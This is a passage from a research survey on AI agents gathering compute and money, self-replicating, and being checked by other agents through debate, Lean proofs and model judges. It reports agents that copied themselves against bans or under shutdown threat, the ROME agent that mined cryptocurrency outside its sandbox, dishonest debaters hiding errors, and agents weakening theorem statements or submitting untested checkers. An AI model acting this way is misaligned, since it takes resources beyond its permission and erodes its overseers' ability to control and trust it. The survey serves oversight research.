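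*Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that more compute makes an agent more capable, which creates a feedback loop. The loop continues only if the added capability brings in more resources than it costs. Using more tokens often doesn't improve the result, as with the coding agents in the previous section.

**The agent can recognise that it needs resources and act to get them.** A current agent may not connect its task with a need for resources, or may try to get them and fail. This objection weakens as models improve.

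An agent may have reasons not to take resources that outweigh the benefit. Developers train models to respect permissions, and an agent that takes resources risks being shut down before it finishes its task. Omohundro allowed for this by describing the drives as tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. Researchers disagree about how reliably training counteracts them. Qu and colleagues expect training to reduce the risk but not remove it, since an agent under pressure to earn money may find that prohibited work pays better.

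Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an agent would want more resources. It could ask, trade or work for them. To predict that it would take them, one also has to show that taking them is easier or cheaper for the agent and that its training doesn't prevent this.

Direct evidence is scarce. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. The two studies of self-preservation placed models in artificial crises, and neither tested whether an agent would gather resources in advance.

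### Replication under load and under threat

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents make more copies of themselves than a task requires. They ran 21 models, counting a model twice if it ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each agent operated an online service on a cluster of machines and had ten trials in each of two tests. In the load test, traffic slowed the service down and the agent had to restore normal operation. In the termination test, an automated process kept removing instances of the service, and the agent had to keep it available.

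For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the model made at least one copy and the percentage in which it made more copies than the task required.

| Model | Load: any copy | Load: too many | Termination: any copy | Termination: too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
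| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% |

Fourteen of the 21 models made too many copies at least once under load, and 11 did so under the threat of termination. A model's behaviour in one test poorly predicted its behaviour in the other. Qwen2.5-72B always made too many copies under load and never did under threat, while Claude Sonnet 4 did nearly the opposite. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same termination results from the same laboratory, so it does not independently confirm them.

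Some of this copying followed instructions to restore the service or keep it available, since adding copies is a normal way to do that. To fully succeed in the termination test, an agent had to set up a separate deployment of its service, which only seven of the 21 ever did. Making too many copies is better evidence of a problem, but the instructions set no maximum, so an agent that added spare capacity as a precaution also counted as making too many.

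Two variations of the load test are more informative because the agents were told not to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from copying itself in all ten trials to none, and o4-mini went from nine trials to two, but Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning still made copies in nine. When the instructions added that an agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as survival pressure weakening the restriction, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban completely, but in their figures Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials, though never more than the task needed.

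The agents in these tests didn't have to pay for anything, and they had direct permission to operate the cluster. For proprietary models, a "copy" contained the agent's software and settings but not the model, which stayed on its provider's computers. The results therefore show how agents use resources available to them, but not whether they could support themselves.

Other replication tests have had mixed results. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because one of the two studies they reviewed found evidence that models could replicate and the other found that they fell short. According to Zhang and colleagues, the positive study reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves from start to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at tasks related to obtaining compute but were less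 consistent at other parts of replication. The report concluded in February 2026 that current systems could not combine the abilities needed to escape human control over long periods.

Newer models have overtaken the ones in these tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports chains of self-replication in controlled tests, though it notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure to run. *Signals in the Noise*, published a month later, still says that current agents cannot replicate fully autonomously, but it relies on a British source from 2025.

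### A server network that paid its own rent

In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) tested the economics of replication separately from the abilities of AI models. They wrote software for servers that distribute openly licensed videos, pay their own rent in Bitcoin and start new servers when they have enough money. Each server checks its finances every 12 hours and follows fixed rules, without a language model. They ran the tests in a simulation of the payment network and the hosting market, using almost the same software that a live server would run.

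A server costs €98 for 30 days, so it must earn €3.27 a day to break even. In the first run, the network started with €10,000 and had no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. Together they ran for 3,061 server-days, almost exactly what €10,000 buys, so copying spread the money over more machines without buying more running time.

In the second run, the network had an income and kept between about 40 and 80 servers running for 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. But the experimenters set the servers' income at ten times their rent, partly because about half of the payments failed to arrive, so the servers still received about five times what they needed. The experimenters also suspended payments whenever the network reached 60 servers, because their computer couldn't handle many more, and the run ended when that computer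 crashed.

So the network met the break-even condition by assumption. Dogariu and Pouwelse say they did not test whether real users would pay. Storage on the network costs about €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the commercial rate, so customers would need a special reason to use it, such as content that other services won't host. The simulation did not test the takedown condition either, since the servers expired for lack of money and nobody tried to remove them. A live version would depend on a single hosting vendor, and the network's developers could change the software on every server with one update.

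The simulation suggests that expansion can spread without any agent wanting it. Its servers had no goals or understanding of what they were doing, yet those that kept less money in reserve before copying themselves had an advantage under the simulated conditions. Each new server inherited its parent's reserve setting with a small random change. After the first 200 days, servers with lower reserve settings made about 50% more copies per day while income was flowing. Servers with higher settings did not survive better when income stopped, perhaps because the pauses were short.

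### The training agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-documented case of an agent taking compute comes from a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's own paper, describes training an agent model called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. During training, the agent used some of the graphics processors provided for the work to mine cryptocurrency, which earns digital money by performing computations. The agent also acted outside the isolated environment the developers had intended for it.

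The first warning came when the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several runs, and the team found that their times matched training episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. No instruction had mentioned cryptocurrency mining, and the tasks didn't require it. The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent faces similar temptations and acts safely.

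The case became widely known in March 2026 through the Axios article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The headline suggests more purpose than the developers' account supports. *Let It Flow* says that the mining diverted compute from training and raised costs, but not how much compute the agent used, how much currency it produced, who received the currency, or whether the agent could have spent it.

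The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which recalls Omohundro's argument that agents seek resources because resources help them achieve their goals. But the developers also say the mining did not help with the assigned tasks. The agent may have been pursuing some other goal, or training may have produced a habit that served no goal. The incident is good evidence that an agent can take compute without being told to, but much weaker evidence about why this agent did.

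The ROME case also shows a limit of checking only an agent's finished work. The developers noticed the mining through network security rather than the measures they used to follow training. A checking agent that saw only ROME's completed tasks could have accepted them all while the mining continued.

### How close self-funding agents are

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They argue that the main components already exist because agents can do some paid work, hold digital money, rent computers and revise their own software. They acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet and that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods.

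Unreliable income is the first difficulty. Qu and colleagues cite 2025 results in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an agent that completes more projects may still not make a profit. One agent, samiopenlife, reports its own unverified result in the title of a blog post, *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything or earn continuously, because one profitable niche may be enough. That is right in principle, but the agent would need reserves to last until its next payment, and the niche could stop being profitable. They note that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, which leaves them exposed to a change in one platform's rules.

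Falling compute prices will help an agent cover its costs, though perhaps less than it seems. One developer reports that its model can run for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. But cheaper compute also lowers costs for competing agents, including those with sponsors, so the price agents can charge for their work may fall too.

Identity checks are another obstacle. Banks and many online services require a legally recognised customer, which is why a person had to open the accounts used in Running Unattended. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, and some model and cloud services accept it. An agent that relies on cryptocurrency can buy only from those services and sell only to customers willing to pay with it, unless a person acts on its behalf. That person could withdraw their help and may be legally responsible for what the agent does.

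The most serious obstacle is dependence on providers. An agent that uses a proprietary model stops working when the company behind the model closes its account, however many copies it has made. An agent could avoid this by running an open model, whose files anyone can download, but it would still need a hosting provider and would have to pay for the hardware. In the replication tests, each instance of an open model had four data-centre graphics processors, far more than a server costing €3.27 a day provides. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer but would not prevent them entirely. They add that even a few could do damage, as early computer viruses did.

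Agents therefore seem close to covering their own costs for a while in a narrow market, using accounts that someone else opened, and some may already do so. An agent that can lose any provider and keep running is much further away, because it would need dependable profits and several places to run. Until then, compute providers can stop an agent even if it controls its own money. A principal can keep similar control over an agent that does paid work by having customers pay into an account the agent can't spend from.

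## What it means to verify another agent's output

A check is a procedure that compares an output with a specification and then accepts or rejects it. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right outputs it rejects. Neither rate is informative alone, since a checker that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of zero. The checks priced earlier caught 80% of wrong files and never rejected a right one, but most real checks make both kinds of mistake. At the earlier prices, a false rejection costs the freight company $3.75 for an unnecessary rewrite, while a false acceptance costs it the $10 that a right file would have been worth, or more if the program sends out wrong bills.

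*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building checks into agents, adds four conditions. The verdict must come from something other than the producer, and it must be binding. Each check must test one level of the specification, such as a single step or the final answer, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. After a finite number of rejections, the system must decline to answer instead of handing over its best attempt.

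Afoud and Wu also separate gates, which are ordinary programs such as compilers and test suites, from judges, which are models that answer questions such programs can't settle. A spending cap is neither, since it stops an agent without evaluating the work. A gate returns the same result every time, but it passes any error that its rule doesn't cover. In their pilot of 47 runs with a small model, gates made eight of the nine corrections.

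### The work, the process, the side effects and the report

A checking agent can examine four things about another agent's work. The artefact is the thing delivered, such as a translated billing file. The process is the series of steps that produced it. Side effects are whatever else the other agent changed or used, and the report is that agent's own account of what it did.

An agent's work can pass one kind of check and fail another. A subagent might deliver a file that works perfectly but includes code copied from a competitor's licensed code, which only a check of the process would show. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, could have passed every check of its finished tasks, because the mining was a side effect. An agent can also sincerely report that "all 40 files compile and pass their tests" when they don't.

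Tomašev and colleagues say that monitoring an agent as it works takes more resources than inspecting its result, but is essential for long or critical tasks. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happened inside it. A checker that reads this reasoning is partly checking the model's own account of what it did, so a log recorded by other software is better evidence.

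Reports matter most in a delegation chain. Suppose agent A delegates a job to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A often has no access to C, so under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, B checks C's work and sends A a signed statement of the result, called an attestation. The signature shows that B made the statement, but not that the statement is true. If B approves 30% of C's mistakes, A receives those with valid signatures too.

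People sometimes use preference scoring or self-assessment in place of verification. A judge that picks the best of three translations will always name a winner, even if all three are wrong. A score becomes a check only when someone sets a threshold and ties it to a requirement. Asking the producing agent whether it succeeded yields another report from the same agent, which will probably repeat any misreading of the specification. Afoud and Wu cite earlier research in which models that reviewed their own work without outside feedback became less accurate.

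### What a pass is worth

A pass makes it more likely that an output is right, but how likely depends on the producer as well as the checker. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)]

Suppose a checker passes 95% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs from a producer that is right 80% of the time and 1,000 from one that is right 40% of the time.

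| | Producer right 80% of the time | Producer right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that pass | 760 of 800 | 380 of 400 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 60 of 200 | 180 of 600 |
| Chance that a passed output is right | 93% | 68% |
| Chance that a rejected output is wrong | 78% | 95% |

The checker is the same in both columns. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, whatever the odds were before. Agents make more mistakes on harder tasks, so if the checker's error rates stay the same, an output that passes is least likely to be right on the hardest tasks, where a principal most needs the check.

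Improving the checker helps mainly if it lets fewer wrong outputs through. With the weaker producer, a checker that accepted every correct output would raise the share of accepted outputs that are correct only from 68% to 69%. To raise that share to 99%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 30% to about 0.6%.

Repeated submission has the opposite effect. Suppose the checker is a model whose verdict varies independently between tries, and the producing agent may submit the same file up to three times. A wrong file then gets through about 66% of the time. With the weaker producer, a passed file is right only about half the time, compared with 40% before checking. Afoud and Wu's limit on rejections helps contain this, as would a rule that the agent must change a rejected file before resubmitting it.

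### Four ways to verify a task

Tomašev and colleagues sort verification into four mechanisms. In direct inspection, the principal examines the result, for example by running tests on the new billing program. This requires skill, tools and access to the work. A principal without them can use a third-party audit by a specialised agent, a human expert or a panel. The reliability of the check then depends on the auditor's error rates.

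A cryptographic proof lets the producing agent show, with mathematical certainty, that it ran a particular program correctly on a particular input, without revealing the data if necessary. But if the program calculates fuel surcharges wrongly, the proof shows only that the agent ran it as written. The fourth mechanism is consensus, in which several agents judge the result and those in the majority earn a reward. The majority can be wrong, particularly if its members tend to make the same mistakes.

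For tasks that don't suit any of these mechanisms, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available test or proof. This is sensible for a 40-file program, but pieces that pass their own checks can still fail to work together. If one new file stores amounts in cents and another reads them as dollars, each may look right to a checker that sees it alone. Afoud and Wu's design includes a separate check of how the parts fit together, but they haven't built it yet.

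To handle disputes, Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a task as successful unless the principal challenges it within a set period. This reduces checking, but wrong outputs are accepted whenever the principal doesn't notice them. If the principal examines one output in ten and catches 70% of the wrong outputs it examines, it will accept 93% of all wrong outputs.

### When checking is easier than producing

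A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from their product can be practically impossible. Someone who has the two primes can therefore quickly prove it to someone who could never have found them. Computer scientists call the class of yes-or-no problems with quickly checkable solutions NP, and delegation works best on tasks that resemble these problems.

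A formal proof can be checked without understanding why it works or knowing how it was found. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on November 20, 2026. Alpöge found it with Claude, and it runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the checking, only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

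Tests also take little compute to run, but they cover only the cases someone tries. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how ten agents wrote a file-compression library and proved in Lean that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger had Claude attack the library with more than 105 million automated test runs, which found no memory faults in the library's own code. Even that many runs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whereas the proof covers every input under a gigabyte.

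Claims that something is absent are often much harder to check than claims that something exists. The same tests exposed a fault in the underlying software that runs Lean programs, and a five-line program was enough to demonstrate it, but nobody can show in five lines that there are no other faults. Suppose an agent searches 10,000 contracts and reports that none contains a certain clause. If exactly one does, a checking agent that rereads 500 of them at random has a 5% chance of finding it. To be sure, the checking agent has to reread all 10,000, which takes as much work as the original search. Mathematics sometimes offers a shortcut. A primality test can establish that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself without trying every candidate, and a proof about a program can rule out a whole class of faults.

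Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify. It usually lacks a full specification because nobody can write down in advance what would make a finding important. Much of its value also depends on claims that something is absent, such as another explanation for a result. If an agent reports that a new discount raised sales by 4%, a checker can redo the arithmetic in seconds, but there is no definite point at which the checker can stop looking for explanations the agent overlooked, such as a competitor's closure.

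### Debate before a weaker judge

A principal may also have to check an agent more capable than any available checker. Theorists studied this situation long before language models, using interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover. Irving and colleagues applied a version with two competing provers to AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, perhaps a person, decides who won.

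A judge limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, can solve the problems in a class called P on its own. It can settle those in NP by checking one agent's proposed solution, and those in PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides play perfectly. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes problems whose full analysis branches into exponentially many cases.

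The extra power comes from letting the opponent choose where to look. Suppose an agent reports the result of a computation with about a million steps, and its opponent says the result is wrong. The agent states what the computation had produced halfway through, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They then split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, one step remains, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem a debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of places proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

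*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate between agents might work for software. One agent writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They narrow their disagreement to which version of a library is installed, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the code.

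Debate relies on the judge being right about the small question at the end, the two agents really competing, and the honest agent being able to find the error. The original theory is weakest on the last point because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest agent claims that it is prime. The agent divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can run a quick primality test and see that a factor exists, but it can't tell which range to challenge without factoring the number, so the dishonest agent will probably win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and report that it also arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

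Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol from some of the same researchers, avoids the problem by requiring the agent that produced the work to write out its complete argument in steps a person could judge. An honest agent can then always win with a realistic amount of computation. The drawback is the length of the argument. In the software example, the agent would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

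Prover-estimator debate also narrows the dispute to one part of the claim, but it changes the opponent's job. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to the error. In the primes example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The estimator wins without finding the factor because the prover doesn't know which range contains it either, so the prover can't reliably show that any estimate is wrong and gains almost nothing.

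Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can counter a dishonest prover using comparable computation, provided each claim splits into only a few parts. The estimator's work grows as 2 to the power of three times the number of parts, so three parts give a factor of 512 and ten give about a billion. An honest prover also needs its argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and each has a 0.5% chance of being flawed. The chance that the flaws overturn the majority is at most 2%. But if an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, a 0.5% chance of error in each step can add up to a 50% chance that the argument fails.

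The protocol rejects a true claim if an honest prover can find only unstable arguments for it. This reduces false acceptances but causes some false rejections, which is usually the right trade for safety but could rule out a lot of good work.

The experimental evidence for debate is weaker than the theory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews experiments in which language models debated and weaker models judged. Debate did not significantly outperform having the judge answer alone, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Training models to debate raised a judge's accuracy by about 4%. These experiments used older models and fairly short questions, so they provide little evidence of how current agents would perform.

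An early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper had an error in its main theorem that came from how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Mistakes in definitions and statements are also the main weakness of machine-checked proof. Lean's kernel accepts almost no invalid proofs, but it checks them against a formal statement that someone has to write and can get wrong.

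In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 124, a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, confirmed the proof in a forum thread started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, but pointed out that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof apparently had no bearing on the harder one in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

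The artefact was the proof, the specification was the formal statement, and the checker was Lean. Lean correctly accepted the proof because it met the specification, but the specification did not express the question that mathematicians cared about. Measured against that question, the same pass would count as a false acceptance, so an error rate is meaningful only once people have agreed on what a right output is. The freight company has the same problem, because if its old program overcharges customers in leap years, "do what the old program did" requires the new one to overcharge them too.

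Such errors are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, records 291 such errors that its contributors have corrected. Nearly half misrepresented the original text, for example by dropping a condition. Another 35% came from the way Lean treats numbers and other objects. For example, one definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean also counts the infinitely many zero coefficients above the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial qualified, and any claim about all such polynomials became trivially true. Only 16 of the 291 errors came from the source. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automated checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, though many of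 the variants overlap.

Asking another model to review the statement doesn't reliably solve this. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, three wrong statements survived several rounds of review by the AI, and a person found them by constructing counterexamples. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), writing the paper's arguments in Lean exposed gaps that several AI reviews had missed. But the first formal version relied on assumptions that the paper didn't make, and these were discovered only when someone compared it with the manuscript.

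A formal proof can also be right when the written proof beside it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors instead and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the written argument would have accepted an error. This has also happened in real research. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), Aristotle repaired a gap in a draft by ChatGPT, and the researchers learned of the gap only after the formal proof was complete.

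Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid motion. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean version needs five and is derived differently. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is proved, but mathematicians who want to build on the paper's intermediate results still have to check those results themselves.

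Faults in the checker are much rarer than misstated theorems. In July 2026 Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, because of a bug in its kernel. This was a real false acceptance, because the proof did not establish the statement. The developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a formal report, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Fixing a kernel bug protects every later proof from it, whereas people have to find misstated theorems one at a time.

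The risk grows when one agent writes both the statement and the proof, because it can make its job easier by weakening the statement. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026), a system that does both, forbid this, but an instruction doesn't ensure that the agent complies. It is safer for someone else to set the statement beforehand. OpenAI's formal proof about fluid motion used a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical changes, so the company could not have adjusted the theorem to suit its proof. Maintainers of the collection also inspect the statement by hand whenever someone proves an open conjecture. A statement set in advance can still be wrong. When *Formal Conjectures* audited 100 of its statements after release, 14 did not match their sources. Three were weaker than intended, which could let a proof pass without settling the real problem, and four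 were impossible to prove as written, so even a correct solution to the original problem would have failed.

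## How well agents check agents in experiments

Researchers measure how often a checker is wrong by giving it outputs they already know to be right or wrong. The checkers imagined for the freight company let through 20% or 30% of wrong files and rejected few or no right ones. The checking programs that real agents wrote for researchers in 2026 mostly erred in the other direction, catching most wrong outputs but also rejecting a large share of right ones.

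### Checkers that reject right answers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to write a checker for each one instead of a solution. The agent saw the same instruction and environment as an agent doing the task, and had to write a program that could pass or fail any attempt. Of the tasks, 95 required a solver to call software tools correctly, 80 to act in a simulated service such as a bank or shop, and 47 to repair real software. The checkers were then run on 4,993 hidden attempts. Of these, 1,566 were right, including some that reached the goal by an unusual route, and 3,427 were wrong, including 798 that tried to trick the checker.

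A checker's score was the percentage of right attempts it accepted plus the percentage of wrong attempts it rejected, minus 100. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. The 19 models' average scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. Every model was better at rejecting wrong attempts (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting right ones (21.1% to 70.2%). GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, accepted 67.4% of right attempts and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones.

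Suppose checkers with GPT-6 Astra's error rates review 1,000 outputs from a producer that is right 80% of the time. They pass about 550, of which 98% are right, and reject about 450, of which only 42% are wrong. A principal could rely on a pass from these checkers but would learn little from a rejection.

In records covering nine models, checkers that rejected every attempt at their task produced 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. In a separate batch, GPT-6 Astra wrote 222 checkers under each of four settings, and 68 to 75 of them rejected every attempt each time. Rewriting the work doesn't help against such a checker. If the freight company's orchestrator allows three attempts at a file, the company pays $12.00 for writing and checking and gets nothing, even if the first version was right.

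Agents in *Veritas* (2026) also rejected correct work on 33 command-line tasks. In nine of the ten set-ups, their checkers accepted fewer than half of the reference solutions, though the count treats a missing verdict as a mistake. The official checks that come with such tasks tend instead to accept incorrect work. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of faults in the official material. In 35 of those 45, the software counted skipped tests as passes.

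### Why the agents' own tests missed the fault

The agents could test their checkers before submitting them by writing a correct solution and an incorrect one and seeing whether the checker accepted only the correct one. Yin and colleagues read the code and working records of 16 checkers that rejected correct solutions. Each of these checkers contained a requirement that the task didn't impose.

In one task, a bank's agent had to submit a customer's credit-card application and record a reason for closing an account. The rules also allowed it to look up the customer's dispute history, which changes nothing. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations but left out that lookup, so the checker rejected all nine correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra's own trial solution didn't use the lookup, so the trial could not have exposed the omission. The trial also failed for an unrelated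 reason, because GPT-6 Astra had used up its test runs. It noted that it had never confirmed a pass and submitted the checker anyway.

Eight of the 16 checkers had never accepted a complete correct solution. The other eight had, but only solutions that happened to satisfy the unnecessary requirement. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, and neither would tests with wrong solutions, since a checker can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. Yin and colleagues chose these 16 to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

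Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high made little difference to its score, which rose by 0.5 points in one set-up and fell by 1.3 in another. But in the first set-up, the number of tasks on which it used all 20 test runs allowed per task rose from 4 to 77 out of 127. Exploring the task and testing the checker both used up these runs, so an agent that explored more could have none left for the final test. The study ran each model only once per task, and newer models may do better.

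### Written programs and model judges

An agent can also judge each output directly instead of writing a program to check it. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using DeepSeek's Flash model on tasks in web services for calendars, messages, files and project tracking. Both methods were tested on the same 99 failed outcomes and 36 successful ones. The programs accepted 3.5% of the failures, compared with 31.7% for direct judging. They also accepted fewer of the successes, 77.8% compared with 98.6%. Direct judging was more accurate overall on a more ordinary mix of outcomes that agents had produced by themselves.

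Model judges can miss even visible faults. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which two small OpenAI models reviewed files of evidence about the state of a computer network. They accepted all six sound files, but also all 24 altered copies, each with one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. A checker with fixed rules accepted the six sound files and rejected all 24 altered copies. The researchers had written its rules for the four kinds of defect they planted, so the result shows that rules are reliable for anticipated faults but doesn't show how well they catch others.

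A checker in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) did better but was far from perfect. It reviewed 229 finished retail tasks, 92 of which agents had completed correctly, and rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the right ones. Results that passed were therefore right 58% of the time, compared with 40% for all results. On 58 airline tasks, it again rejected 61% of the wrong results, but it also rejected 7 of the 17 right ones.

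| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra (Yin and colleagues) | up to 5% | 33% |
| Programs written by DeepSeek Flash (Ning and colleagues) | 3.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash judging directly (Ning and colleagues) | 32% | 1% |
| Final check of retail tasks | 39% | 17% |
| Final check of airline tasks | 39% | 41% |
| Two small models judging network evidence | 100% | 0% |

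The tasks differ too much to rank the checkers, but no checker here has low rates of both false acceptances and false rejections. Changing the model can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), switching one checker to GPT-5.4 led to about 27 fewer false acceptances and about 238 more false rejections per pass through the test set.

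### When a rejection spoils right work

A false rejection can do more harm than causing an unnecessary rewrite. Ning and colleagues saved agents' work partway through 44 runs, two for each of 22 tasks, and continued each run under different rules. Under one rule, the agent received a neutral message asking it to finish the original request and preserve what it had already done. Under another, a program had to approve the result before delivery, and if it rejected the result, the agent was told only that its work had not been accepted. Agents delivered correct results in 42 runs with the neutral message, 33 with the program, and 41 when a model judge replaced the program.

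In one case, an agent had correctly assigned some work to a company's current Backend team. The checking program, written when that name referred to another team, rejected the result. The agent then wrongly moved two items to the old team, and the program accepted the change. The rejections in the experiment gave no reasons, so a checker that explained its objections might do better, although an agent that defers to its checker can still follow a wrong explanation.

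### One proof attempt from start to finish

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) recorded every model call in a system that searched for a proof no computer could check. The problem concerns two parties who exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. Mathematicians know that some code can survive the erasure of 3/5 of the communication and that no code can survive the erasure of 2/3, but they don't know where the limit lies between those values.

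In one run, a proving agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro declared that the limit was exactly 3/5. A coordinating model checked only whether the attempt was presented as complete. It was, so the system sent it to three checkers, based on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which had to approve it. The Gemini checker found fatal flaws in the argument, and the GPT checker also rejected it. The call to Claude failed with a technical error, which the system stored as "not approved", the same value it used when a checker reviewed a proof and rejected it. The stored verdicts therefore showed three rejections, although only two checkers had read the proof.

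The system next searched the attempt and its reviews for lemmas, small proven results that later provers could reuse. It saved one lemma from the attempt and three from the reviews. A prover that retrieved one of those three would get no indication that it came from a criticism of a failed argument.

### Ten checks that could not end in acceptance

The same fault affected most of the study. Three runs, which cost $5,694 and took 186 hours, sent 12 attempts to the checkers. The Claude checker returned no usable verdict on ten of them, because eight replies were unreadable and two calls failed. The system required unanimous approval, so it would have rejected those ten attempts however good they were. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the operators.

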